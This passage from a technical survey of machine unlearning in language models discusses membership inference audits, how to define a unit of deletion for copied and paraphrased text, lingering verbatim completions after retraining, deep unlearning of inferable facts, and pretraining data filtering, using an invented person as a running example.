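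For each deleted photograph, the organisers compared the outputs of 512 unlearned and 512 retrained models. They tried many decision rules for telling the two groups apart, computed the ε each rule implied, and kept the largest ε, so a method had to withstand the best attack on every photograph. Each increase of 0.5 in ε halved the points for that photograph. The final score also fell if the unlearned model was less accurate than the retrained one.

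Several leading entries beat the established methods on this measure. Most first damaged the model, for example by resetting some layers or adding noise, then repaired it by training on the retain set. The entry with the best forgetting score removed 99 per cent of the weights, and lost much of its advantage once accuracy was counted too. The organisers acknowledge that the entrants had tuned their methods to this score, while the established methods may have been developed with other aims.

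Many papers take the most common shortcut and report only the difference between the unlearned and retrained models' accuracy on the forget set. The contest also showed that this difference is a poor measure of forgetting, because several methods had similar differences but very different forgetting scores.

Testing this carefully takes a lot of compute. In the most rigorous version, the organisers repeated the comparison 20 times, each time with 1,024 newly trained original models and 1,024 newly retrained ones, for a total of over 40,000 training runs. They concede that if a developer had to do this for every deletion request, retraining once would take far less compute. A developer could instead test a method thoroughly once and then trust it on later requests, but that requires evidence that its performance carries over. Experiments by Yu and colleagues suggest that it may not, since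 the order of training stages changed the outcome.

### Why the test weakens for language models

All these attacks depend on a model behaving differently on its training examples than on new ones. Large language models are typically trained on each document only once or a few times, among billions of others, so the difference may be tiny. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran five common attacks on the Pythia models and found that most did little better than chance on most types of text. They also found that many "non-members" shared long phrases with the training data, which makes it unclear what counts as a member.

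Other researchers had reported much better results, with AUCs of around 0.8, but many of their test sets were flawed. Because developers rarely publish their training data, the researchers used text from before a model's cutoff date as members and newer text as non-members. The two groups then differ in topics, names and vocabulary. A program that searched for mentions of recent events could separate them without using the model. In an unlearning audit, this flaw could make a perfect method look like a failure, since even a retrained model would respond differently to the older and newer texts.

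The attacks in these studies were also weak, because almost nobody could afford to train shadow versions of a language model. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested whether the attacks or the models caused the poor results in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained over 4,000 models with the GPT-2 architecture, ranging from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on random halves of a collection of web text. This avoids the date problem, since chance alone decides which texts are members. They ran LiRA with 128 shadow models, which they call reference models. Doubling these to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2 per cent.

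In the main experiment, each model made a single pass through about 20 tokens of text per parameter, an amount that a well-known scaling law recommends:

| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

The attack works, but not well. Hayes and colleagues had expected similar values for all sizes and can't fully explain the differences. The results for single documents were also unstable. For many members, the attack's prediction could change with the random order of the training data.

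Membership inference works much better when a model has trained on the same text more than once. On a model with 44 million parameters, it had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass through the full dataset. When the researchers trained the model on half the data twice, keeping the total amount of text the same, the AUC was 0.744. On a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Longer documents and documents from late in training were also easier to detect.

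These models are tiny compared with those companies now sell, and it is uncertain how the results would carry over. For a fixed dataset, larger models were more vulnerable. But the study gives a rough upper limit on how well outsiders could attack models like these, because no publisher or private person could train 128 copies of a company's model on samples of the company's data.

*Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) argues that the attacks do work on language models when they combine evidence from several documents. Suppose that training on a document shifts its score by a fifth of a standard deviation, which gives an AUC of about 0.56. If the scores of 100 such documents are independent, their average shifts by two of its own standard deviations, and the AUC rises to 0.92. A newspaper could therefore test whether a developer had removed its archive, even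 if nobody could tell whether any one article had been removed. Mara Lind could not run the same test, because her name appears in only three documents.

### Who can rely on a positive result?

In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) tested LiRA on classifiers trained with standard precautions against overfitting, which made the attack much weaker and the classifiers more accurate. They also set the attack's threshold using only shadow models, since a real attacker has no labelled examples from the target, and assumed that at most 10 per cent of the records in question were members.

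The last assumption matters because false alarms make up a larger share of the flagged records when members are rare. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues found that LiRA detected 8.4 per cent of members and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of non-members. At these rates, about 99 per cent of flagged records are members if half of all candidates are members, but this falls to less than half if only one candidate in a hundred is a member. Jebreel and colleagues also found that repeated runs of the attack flagged quite different sets of records as vulnerable, although the overall ranking of records was more stable.

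This weakens an outsider's unlearning audit more than a developer's. A developer knows which records were in the training data, so it can test equal numbers of deleted and unseen records and measure the error rates directly. An outsider trying to prove that a company kept using a deleted record has none of these advantages and would have to persuade a court or regulator with a single uncertain score.

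### Passing a test that was nearly impossible to fail

Membership inference is a poor audit of unlearning in language models because its score changes little even when the data is fully removed. For the model with 489 million parameters, LiRA's AUC is 0.547 if the developer removes nothing and 0.5 if the developer retrains without the forget set. The difference is less than 0.05, so a good score after unlearning is almost guaranteed. Audits of classifiers are more informative because the attack is more accurate to begin with. In the 2024 experiments on CIFAR-10, it was over 78 per cent accurate before unlearning.

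If a membership inference attack does little better than chance before unlearning, the documents may have barely influenced the model. In that case, retraining equivalence requires almost no change to the model, as Triantafillou and colleagues note in their 2026 paper. Alternatively, the attack may have failed to detect the documents' influence.

The second is a real possibility, as a recent attack on fine-tuned language models shows. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) reports that the best evidence that a text was in the fine-tuning data comes from the tokens the fine-tuned model gets wrong. Both the fine-tuned model and the original tend to predict easy tokens correctly, so those tokens are weak evidence. But if the text was in the fine-tuning data, the fine-tuned model often gives the correct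 token a higher probability than the original does, even where its top guess is wrong.

Their attack runs the text through both models once, and trains nothing. At each wrong guess, it computes how much fine-tuning changed the log-probability of the correct token. It then divides the sum of all the increases, P, by the sum of all the decreases, N:

$$\mathrm{EZ} = \frac{P}{N}$$

If a text has three such tokens, with changes of +0.5, +0.3 and −0.2, its score is 0.8/0.2 = 4. High scores suggest membership. On a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, the attack detected 66.3 per cent of members at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, while the best earlier attack detected 17.5 per cent on the same model. A developer who had used the older attack would have seriously underestimated how many members could be detected.

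The fine-tuning method affects the results of membership inference as much as the choice of attack does. When Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned all of GPT-2's parameters on news articles, they detected 82.6 per cent of members at the same false-positive rate. When they used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of new ones, they detected 1.5 per cent. An unlearning method could hardly fail this test on the LoRA model, because the attack detects so few members even before unlearning, but it might fail on the fully fine-tuned model.

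Developers can check whether passing an audit is meaningful by reporting the attack's score on the original model and, where possible, on a model retrained without the data. If the two scores are close, the audit can't distinguish a good unlearning method from no unlearning at all. The gap is usually larger for fine-tuned models than for models trained only once on a text from a web crawl, but the web data is what most publishers and private individuals would want removed.

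### Membership is not knowledge

Even a perfect membership inference attack would show only whether a document was in the training data, not whether the model can reproduce it. In 2025, Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how detectable a text was and how easily someone could extract it from their model with 140 million parameters. People often treat membership as a stand-in for extractability because both seem to depend on memorisation. The researchers took the 1,000 texts that the LiRA attack rated most likely to be members, of which 713 were. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and calculated the probability of the next 50. For the member that was easiest to extract, the probability was about 1 in 100,000, so an attacker would need some 230,000 attempts to have a 90 per cent chance of seeing it.

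A publisher worried about copying could therefore be alarmed by a positive result for an article that the model would almost never reproduce. The reverse error is more serious for unlearning. Triantafillou and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper against using membership inference to check whether a model has lost dangerous knowledge. The attack may fail on every example in the forget set while the model still knows the subject from other texts. A sign of this would be the attack still succeeding on related examples outside the forget set. The privacy leakage score in benchmarks such as MUSE therefore measures something different from their questions about content.

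In the invented case of Mara Lind, a model is retrained without document A, so no membership inference attack can show that document A was in its training data. But the model still usually gives her birthplace as "Tromsø".

Suppose the developer keeps the original model and uses gradient ascent on document A until the probability of "Tromsø" is 0.02. This is what Mara Lind wanted, at least for this question. But a model retrained without A would assign a fairly high probability to the sentence "Mara Lind was born in Tromsø", while this model assigns it an abnormally low one. U-LiRA would detect the difference and report that unlearning had failed. An auditor who relied on membership inference would therefore reject this model even though it conceals her birthplace, and approve the model that reveals it.

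## What is one "data point" when text is copied and reworded?

An auditor can test whether a developer trained a model on document A only if it is clear what counts as document A. Retraining equivalence and certified removal, the other two ideas from the classifier era, need the same clarity. Retraining equivalence compares the unlearned model with one trained on D∖F, so every example must be either in F or outside it. Certified removal compares training with and without an example x. If the examples are photographs of digits, the developer can check a list of files to see whether a given example is in D or F.

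Text is harder because people copy and rewrite it. Suppose a newspaper withdraws an article, and the developer deletes the newspaper's page from the training data. Another site has reprinted the article under a new headline, and a blog has quoted half of it and paraphrased the rest. The definitions start from a given list of examples, so we can't use them to decide whether the article is still in the training data.

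Even texts that nobody copied on purpose overlap a great deal. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* measured this for the Pile, the text collection behind the Pythia models, by calculating what share of the 7-grams (runs of seven consecutive words) in held-out texts also occurred in the training data. The average was 32.5 per cent for Wikipedia articles, 62.3 per cent for legal texts and 76.9 per cent for computer code. Membership inference became much easier when the researchers kept only the held-out texts with an overlap of 20 per cent or less. The AUC of one unchanged attack on biomedical papers rose from 0.51 to 0.79 because the remaining held-out texts were less like the training data.

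The same researchers also edited texts that the models had trained on, replacing 5 per cent of the tokens with others of similar meaning. At thresholds that wrongly flagged 10 per cent of genuine non-members as members, the attacks flagged only 2.3 to 8.2 per cent of the edited texts. They therefore flagged lightly edited copies of training texts less often than texts the models had never trained on. Someone trying to find out a company's plans would learn the same thing from "Product launch in Q2, 2025" and "Q2 2025 release", but only one of them may be a member.

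### Six possible units of deletion

Before anyone can delete "the data", someone has to choose a *unit of deletion*, meaning what counts as one item to be forgotten. People who ask for deletion have different units in mind:

| Unit | Who might ask for its deletion | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact string | Someone whose password or card number has leaked | The same number survives if it is spelled out in words |
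| Overlapping n-gram | A developer who wants test questions out of the training data | Common phrases match unrelated texts |
| Near-duplicate | A publisher whose articles other sites reprint | Someone has to decide how similar is similar enough |
| Document | A website that withdraws a page | Quotations and paraphrases elsewhere survive |
| Person | Someone who invokes the right to erasure | Other people have written about them too |
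| Fact or concept | Mara Lind, or a safety team worried about toxic molecules | Nobody can list every text that bears on it |

Removal works best for the units near the top. Bogen and colleagues see no obvious way to turn a request to delete a concept such as "Spiderman" into a task an algorithm could carry out.

The law gives the right to erasure to people, but a person doesn't work as the unit of deletion for text, because other people repeat and allude to what that person wrote. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which Alice texts Bob that she is getting a divorce. Bob asks her about custody of the children, and later mentions the divorce to Charlie. If a developer deletes everything Alice wrote, Bob's question still reveals the divorce. Even deleting Alice and Bob's whole conversation would not remove what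 Bob told Charlie in a conversation she took no part in.

Researchers have long used the emails of the energy company Enron as a dataset. In one of them, Brown and colleagues found, an employee sent his wife's social security number to a colleague to arrange insurance. She did not work at Enron and had not written the email, so deleting all the text she wrote would have left her number in the dataset. To have the email deleted, she would have to ask the developer to delete her husband's text, and perhaps his colleague's reply.

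Secrets can also have far more than two owners. Over 300 journalists exchanged messages about the Panama Papers, a leak of documents on shell companies, for more than a year before they published anything. Their messages shared a subject but not necessarily any wording, so a search for duplicates would not have grouped them. Brown and colleagues argue that information can stay private no matter how many people share it. But under the group bounds described earlier, differential privacy protects that information less as the group grows.

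Researchers have applied differential privacy to single words, sentences, documents and everything a user wrote. According to Brown and colleagues, words and sentences are convenient for training, but removing one sentence rarely hides more than a password. Ideally the unit would be the secret, whoever wrote it down. That would require knowing where each secret begins and ends, and differential privacy was meant to work without that knowledge. Brown and colleagues recommend training only on text that its authors intended for the public. This would have kept Alice's messages out of the model, but it doesn't help Mara Lind if her birthplace appears in a published encyclopedia.

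### How much does a near-copy count?

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much of a text's influence remains if a developer deletes it but leaves edited copies. They created 200 artificial passages of 100 tokens each, picked about half at random, and inserted each of those into a collection of books ten times, once in its original form and nine times with changes. They then continued training existing language models on the books and used membership inference to measure how well the models remembered the original passages.

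For comparison, they repeated the experiment with only exact copies. This gave them the *exact duplicate equivalent* ρ, the number of exact copies that have the same effect as one altered copy. If ρ is 1, altering the copy made no difference, and if ρ is 0, the altered copy added nothing to the model's memorization of the original.

| Change to the copy | ρ |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted after every 20 tokens | 0.83 |
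| 10 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 50 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| Passage paraphrased by another language model | 0.13 to 0.34 |

If a developer deletes the original passage but misses nine copies in which a tenth of the tokens differ, then at ρ = 0.65 those copies have the same effect as nearly six exact copies (9 × 0.65 = 5.85).

Paraphrases had less effect, and most of that effect seems to come from wording they shared with the original. GPT-4o's paraphrases kept 29 per cent of the original's 4-grams and had a ρ of 0.34, while a small Llama model's paraphrases kept 8 per cent and had a ρ of 0.13. Shilov and colleagues conclude that memorisation depends mainly on shared tokens and much less on shared meaning. Their models had under 3 billion parameters and received only some additional training, so they caution that larger models trained from scratch might behave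 differently.

These figures measure how well a model memorizes a passage's wording, but a model can learn a fact from a paraphrase that doesn't help it memorize the original sentence. In the invented case of Mara Lind, document B gives her birthplace in other words. Its ρ with respect to document A might be as low as 0.13, but removing B as well as A lowers the probability of "Tromsø" from 0.7 to 0.4. A publisher who cares about document A's wording could ignore B, but Mara Lind could not, because B makes the model more likely to give her birthplace.

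Near-copies are also common in real training data. Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a collection of 627 billion tokens from which its makers had already removed nearly identical documents. They selected 100 sequences that each occurred about 1,000 times and estimated that each had an average of another 4,000 near-copies within 14 token edits and over 20,000 within 50. Most text has far fewer copies than these sequences, but over 700,000 sequences in the collection occur at least 1,000 times.

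Some of the near-copies came from Wikipedia articles about French communes, which follow one template and differ in little more than the name and a few details. These articles are near-duplicates in wording, though each is about a different place. If a commune asked for the deletion of its article and all near-duplicates, granting the request would also delete its neighbours' articles.

### Deleting the text and training again

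Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested what happens when a developer deletes texts from the training data and really does retrain from scratch. Their definition of membership comes in different strengths. A text x is an *n-gram member* of a dataset D if it shares at least one run of n consecutive tokens with any text y in D:

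$$\text{n-grams}(x) \cap \text{n-grams}(y) \neq \varnothing \quad \text{for some } y \in D$$

When n equals the length of x, only an exact copy of x counts. A smaller n makes the definition broader. Developers already use rules like this to check whether test questions have leaked into training data. For GPT-4, OpenAI looked for shared strings of 50 characters, and for Llama 3, Meta looked for shared runs of eight tokens.

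The experiment had four steps:

1. Train models with the GPT-2 architecture, ranging from 304 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on 33.6 billion tokens from a collection of educational web pages.
2. Take the first 50 tokens of every training document and prompt the model with the first 25. If the model reproduces the other 25 exactly when it always picks the most probable token, add the sequence to a list.
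3. Go through the training data and delete every 50-token window that shares an n-gram with any sequence on the list.
4. Train a new model from scratch on the remaining data, and test whether it can still complete the sequences.

The model with 1.6 billion parameters completed 151,598 sequences. The researchers then filtered its training data at four strengths and trained a new model each time:

| Shortest match that the filter deletes | Training data deleted | Sequences the new model still completed |
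|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens (exact copies) | 0.05% | 40.1% |
| 20 tokens | 0.6% | 8.0% |
| 10 tokens | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 5 tokens | 31% | 1.1% |

After exact removal, the new model still completed about 60,700 sequences that its training data no longer contained. Even after the researchers deleted every five-token match, about 1,650 remained. Liu and colleagues call these *lingering sequences*. The other model sizes gave similar results, with 40 to 48 per cent of sequences lingering after exact removal and 1.0 to 1.8 per cent after the five-token filter.

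Many of the sequences that survived exact removal had near-copies in the training data. One began "The Sixth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution reads" and went on to quote the amendment. The filter deleted that sequence, but not pages that introduced the quotation differently, left out a few words or wrote "state" without a capital letter. Others were boilerplate, such as text on a website about surnames where only the surname changes from page to page.

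Stronger filters removed most of these near-copies, and a growing share of the sequences that still lingered were ones a model could work out. These included the ten times table, the letters of the alphabet in a glossary's menu, and the days of a week in December with their dates. Another sequence, a numbered list of the first American presidents and their years in office, was closer to general knowledge.

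The researchers used three rough checks to confirm this shift towards predictable patterns. They tested whether the original GPT-2 could complete the lingering sequences, tested whether a model trained on a separate part of the web collection could do so, and asked Gemini 1.5 Pro whether each sequence continued a pattern. All three measures rose as the filters became stronger. Liu and colleagues found no case of what they call creative generalisation, in which a model produces the text with neither near-copies nor a recognisable pattern to go on. The evidence for near-copies is limited, however. Because searching 33.6 billion tokens takes a lot of computation, they looked for near-copies of only six randomly chosen sequences, and found them for all six.

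The 40 per cent figure covers only sequences that the first model could already complete. These tend to occur many times or follow a pattern, so the figure doesn't apply to text in general. A news article that exists in a single copy would be much less likely to linger. But when a developer gets a complaint about verbatim copying, it concerns the same kind of text that the experiment selected.

Each new model has been retrained, so if the unit of deletion is the exact string, it fully meets the standard of retraining equivalence. Yet it can still reproduce tens of thousands of the deleted strings word for word. Liu and colleagues therefore warn that unlearning alone may not stop a model from generating a particular text. Their result also weakens a common form of evidence that a developer never deleted a page. When a publisher prompts a model with the start of a paragraph and gets back the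 rest, the developer may still have deleted the page and retrained the model.

Liu and colleagues also show that someone can construct training data that shares no n-gram with a chosen text and still makes a model reproduce that text. Counting close neighbours of a text as members does not solve the problem either. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) reports that an attacker who adds text to the training data can make membership tests unreliable under several common definitions of a neighbour.

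### A filter for Mara Lind's birthplace

The invented documents about Mara Lind are short enough to filter by hand, counting words instead of tokens. Suppose the four documents read as follows:

- **A:** "Mara Lind was born in Tromsø."
- **B:** "Tromsø is the birthplace of Mara Lind."
- **C:** "Mara Lind was born in the same hospital as her brother."
- **D:** "That hospital is in Tromsø."

The developer wants to delete document A along with everything that matches it.

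| Shortest match | Documents deleted | Phrases that also match pages about other people |
|---|---|---|
| 6 words | A | None |
| 5 words | A and C | None, unless they share her surname |
| 3 words | A and C | "was born in", "born in Tromsø" |
| 2 words | A, B, C and D | "was born", "born in", "in Tromsø" |

With a minimum match of five words, the filter keeps document B, which gives her birthplace, but deletes document C, which doesn't. With a minimum of three words, it still keeps B, and it also deletes part of almost every biography on the web, because so many contain "was born in". B shares only her name with A, so the developer has to lower the minimum to two words to delete it. The filter then also deletes D, but only because D contains the words "in Tromsø".

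A better tool could compare meanings instead of words and identify B as a copy of A. It would still need a rule for how close in meaning two texts must be to count as copies. Comparing meanings would also give no basis for treating C and D as copies of A.

### One fact in ten shards

The choice of unit also determines whether sharding saves any work. SISA is fast because a deleted example affects only the model trained on its shard. Suppose that a developer has ten shards and the unit is a fact that appears in 20 documents, which the developer assigned to shards at random. A given document misses a given shard with probability 0.9, so all 20 documents miss it with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. The expected number of affected shards is

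$$10 \times (1 - 0.9^{20}) \approx 8.8$$

The developer therefore has to retrain almost nine of the ten models to remove one fact. With five documents, the expected number is 4.1, and with 100 it is nearly all ten. Saving checkpoints within each shard reduces the work somewhat, but a shard that contains several of the documents must be retrained from the checkpoint before the earliest of them.

The developer could avoid this by putting all documents about the same fact into one shard, but would have to do so before training, when nobody knows which facts people will want removed. Most documents also contain more than one fact. An encyclopedia article about Tromsø might mention hundreds of people, and would belong in the same shard as every other document about them. Those documents mention further people, so the group could soon include much of the dataset.

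### Too narrow or too wide

Widening the unit catches more copies but also deletes other people's text. In the filtering experiment, the 151,598 sequences contained about 7.6 million tokens, but Liu and colleagues had to delete about 10.4 billion tokens, nearly 1,400 times as many, to remove every five-token match. Most of that text presumably came from pages that shared only a common phrase with the sequences. A single request would delete far less text, but the developer of a widely used model could receive many thousands of requests.

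For verbatim copying, a filter of around ten tokens is a reasonable compromise that a publisher and a developer could plausibly agree on. The ten-token filter deleted only 1.6 per cent of the training data and left 2.6 per cent of the sequences, many of them patterns that no author could claim. Shortening the filter to five tokens removed few additional sequences but deleted almost a third of the dataset.

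No match length works as well for a fact, because people can express it in sentences that have almost no words in common. A filter that looks for matches of three or more words leaves document B in the training data, while a filter that looks for two-word matches deletes text about where unrelated people were born.

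## What if the remaining data still teach what was deleted?

A wide enough filter would remove every copy and paraphrase of a fact from the training data, but a model can still produce the fact. The model may deduce it from other facts in the data or guess it from similar cases, or a user may supply the missing piece in the prompt. Retraining equivalence permits all of this, because a model retrained without the deleted data could do the same. Researchers disagree about whether this is a flaw in the standard.

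### Two ways to break an inference

Suppose the developer has removed documents A and B, the only ones that state Mara Lind's birthplace. The model can still infer it from C (she was born in the same hospital as her brother) and D (that hospital is in Tromsø). Removing either document blocks the inference, since it requires both. But removing C also deletes a fact about her brother, and removing D deletes the hospital's location, which other people may want to know. If many other pages give that location, the model can still make the inference without D, so the developer has to remove C.

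Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, turn this into a definition. Let K be the set of facts a model knows and R a set of rules, such as "if X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then Y is X's child". The *deductive closure* Ω(K, R) contains K and everything that follows from K by the rules. An unlearning method that removes a set of facts U *deeply unlearns* the fact k if

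$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U, R)$$

The set U is minimal if no smaller part of it would be enough. In Mara Lind's case, A and B state the same fact, so there are two minimal sets. One contains her birthplace and the shared hospital, and the other contains her birthplace and the hospital's location.

Wu and colleagues score a method by *recall*, the share of a minimal set that the method removed. They use whichever minimal set gives the highest recall. A method that removes only Mara Lind's birthplace has a recall of 1/2. *Accuracy* is the share of facts outside that minimal set that the model still knows.

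The experiment used 100 invented people, with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, and 48 rules for deducing one relationship from others. Four language models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters were fine-tuned on these facts. The experiment then tested four unlearning methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, by trying to remove each of 55 relationships separately. Hiding one relationship could require removing more than ten facts. For over half of the facts, a random search found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets of facts to remove.

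No method averaged 80 per cent on both measures. The best result came from gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B, which kept 77 per cent of the other facts once recall had reached 80 per cent. The model therefore lost about 160 of the 700 facts to hide one. The hidden fact might still have been deducible, since a single intact chain of facts is enough to deduce it. When gradient ascent had to remove only the target fact, it could do so with little loss of accuracy.

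### Chains of real facts

Real facts seldom follow strict rules, so Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, used a language model as the judge instead. They picked 200 facts that each of two models knew, from a database of over a million facts drawn largely from Wikipedia. After applying several unlearning methods, they looked for chains of up to three related facts that the model still accepted. They gave these, with the model's confidence in each, to a stronger language model, which rated from 0 to 5 how surely the deleted fact followed. In most tests, counting the related facts lowered measured forgetting by at least 20 per cent. For NPO on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, it fell from 0.39 to 0.24, where 1 is complete forgetting.

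In one case, the model no longer confidently accepted that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto, but it still accepted that the firm is known for its link with Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. The judge inferred the deleted fact from these two. This was a good guess but not proof, because a property company can own buildings by many architects. Wei and colleagues allow for such cases by setting a threshold on how strongly the remaining facts may support the deleted one. Someone has to choose that threshold, and a strict one would count a fact as remembered whenever a clever reader could guess it.

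Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, try to choose the deletion that does the least damage. Each fact can be drawn as a line between two names. Mara Lind is joined to the hospital, and the hospital to Tromsø, so a path runs from her to the city. A *cut* is a set of lines whose removal breaks every such path. Their method searches for paths in the model's own knowledge and picks the cut in which the model's total confidence is lowest. If the model is 60 per cent confident about the shared hospital and 90 per cent confident about the hospital's location, the method removes the first fact. Confidence is a crude measure of damage, since it does not reflect how much anyone would miss the fact.

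They tested this on 100 facts from the Harry Potter novels for each of two recent models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B. These are the results with gradient ascent:

| Model | Facts removed | Forgetting | Nearby facts unchanged | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Targets only | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Qwen | Targets and all supporting facts | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Qwen | Targets and the cut | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
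| Gemma | Targets only | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Gemma | Targets and all supporting facts | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemma | Targets and the cut | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.70 |

The forgetting score measures how far the model has lost the chains that support each target. Removing every supporting fact ruined Gemma, so its perfect score is meaningless. The cut kept Gemma usable but left much of the support in place. On Qwen, the cut saved only slightly more of the nearby facts than removing everything did. Forgetting also worsened with more requests. Averaged over five unlearning methods, Qwen's score was 0.99 for 50 targets and 0.73 for 200. The method can cut only the supporting paths its search finds, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the search may have missed more of them for the added targets.

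### Facts that no document contains

The deep-unlearning tests check whether a model still has the pieces of an inference, which a user could extract and combine, but not whether the model combines them itself. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) found in *Connecting the Dots* that models sometimes do this during training.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between well-known cities and five places with code names. One training example might give the distance from "City 50337" to Sydney as 16,900 km. "City 50337" was Paris, but this fact was not in any of the examples. To make the task harder, they used only known cities at least 2,000 km away and added noise to the distances. They trained each model on 5,045 examples per place, or 25,225 in total.

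When asked which city a code name stood for, the models answered correctly 56 per cent of the time, averaged over ten training runs. When asked to pick a typical food of the hidden city's country from among the foods of neighbouring countries, they gave the right one an average probability of 57 per cent. The prompts contained none of the distances, and the models answered without writing out any reasoning. GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers put up to 200 training examples in the prompt instead of training it on them. The researchers conclude that the models probably worked out the cities during fine-tuning.

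This makes deletion much harder than with C and D, where removing one document breaks the chain. Removing one distance to Paris leaves over 5,000 others, so each example has a memorisation score near 0 for the question "What is City 50337?". To keep the model from learning the answer, someone would have to remove a large share of the examples, each of which looks like a harmless geographical fact.

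In another task, the models were trained on single flips of biased coins. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish, with 90 per cent confidence, a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time from one that lands heads 80 per cent of the time. The probability a model gave to "0.8" was enough to identify the coin it had trained on in 22 of 24 runs of GPT-3.5 and all eight runs of GPT-4.

The models did poorly on harder tasks, such as naming two functions that had produced a mixed set of numbers. Treutlein and colleagues thought it unlikely that the models of 2024 could piece together dangerous knowledge, because that would take far more complex reasoning and the hints would be scattered among irrelevant documents. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both, and today's models are much more capable than either. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can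 also use facts from earlier training data to draw conclusions about examples they meet later. A developer who checks only one stage of training may therefore miss either the facts or the examples that a model combines to reach a conclusion.

### Guessing from similar cases

A model can also produce deleted content by generalising, without any facts about the particular case. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a phone number. After the developer removes every document that contains it, the model can still generate phone numbers from the general format it has learned, and may produce that one. If all numbers in a town differ only in the last four digits, a random ending has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching a given number. A match does little harm by itself, because the output does not show whose number it is.

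Bogen and colleagues also describe a more worrying case, in which a developer removes one person's records and retrains the model, but the training data still include many people who resemble her. When a user enters publicly known facts about her, such as her age group and address, the model infers her state of health. The developer has fully met the standard of retraining equivalence, because the retrained model learned nothing from her records. It draws the inference from a general pattern, which may also be what makes it useful to doctors. Bogen and colleagues note that even a wrong inference might violate her privacy.

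It is hard to decide which data to delete when removing a fictional character. A developer who wants to remove Spiderman could delete all the copyrighted images of him that it can find, but that is too narrow if photographs of people in Spiderman costumes remain. Deleting everything about comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and human figures would probably work, but would ruin the model for other purposes. Each choice defines a different forget set with its own retrained model, so "the model retrained without Spiderman" does not refer to a particular model until someone chooses a forget set.

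The image generator CommonCanvas shows what happens with a narrow boundary. Its developers trained it only on images with Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse. The dataset contains no unlicensed, copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, so Bogen and colleagues treat the model as an example of what retraining without them would produce. Given the prompt "Mickey Mouse", it still draws a recognisable Mickey Mouse. It could have learned his appearance from people's own photographs, taken at places such as Disney World. CommonCanvas is therefore strong evidence that removing the rights holder's pictures is not enough to stop a model from drawing the character. It is only weak evidence for generalisation, because the training data do show him.

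### What a model learns without a whole topic

Developers can test how far generalisation goes by removing an entire subject before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for areas of biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. They compiled a list of technical terms from 24,453 papers and flagged every document that contained at least two of the terms. Their strong filter removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.42 per cent of the main training data. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

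The filtered models did badly on multiple-choice questions about the removed subject, but O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities. The models still lacked knowledge of the subject after the researchers tried to teach it to them through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while keeping biology, a neighbouring subject. They filtered single tokens rather than whole documents. A classifier marked the medical tokens, which the researchers either ignored during training or replaced with a placeholder. Their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored about as well as random guessing on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects.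 A model trained on unfiltered text needed only about 1/7,000 of the computation to predict medical text as well as these models did, compared with about 1/30 when the researchers filtered whole documents. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models.

Models can learn a good deal from short passages. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned basic French from French phrases quoted in English documents.

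These results suggest that a model will not always re-derive what a developer removes, since models that had learned biology did not work out medicine from it. However, the models were small, and larger ones that reason at length before answering might reconstruct more. Gaps in the filter also matter less when the target is a whole field than when it is a single fact, which one missed sentence can reveal.

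Filtering broadly also deletes text that should have been kept. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98 per cent of the text it was meant to catch, but only 44 per cent of what it removed was such text. In total, it removed over 8 per cent of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little because they considered missing a document worse than losing one unnecessarily. To reduce the loss, they had a classifier check the flagged documents in the last stage of training, which cut the share removed at that stage from 9.36 to 4.96 per cent.

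### Putting knowledge back through the prompt

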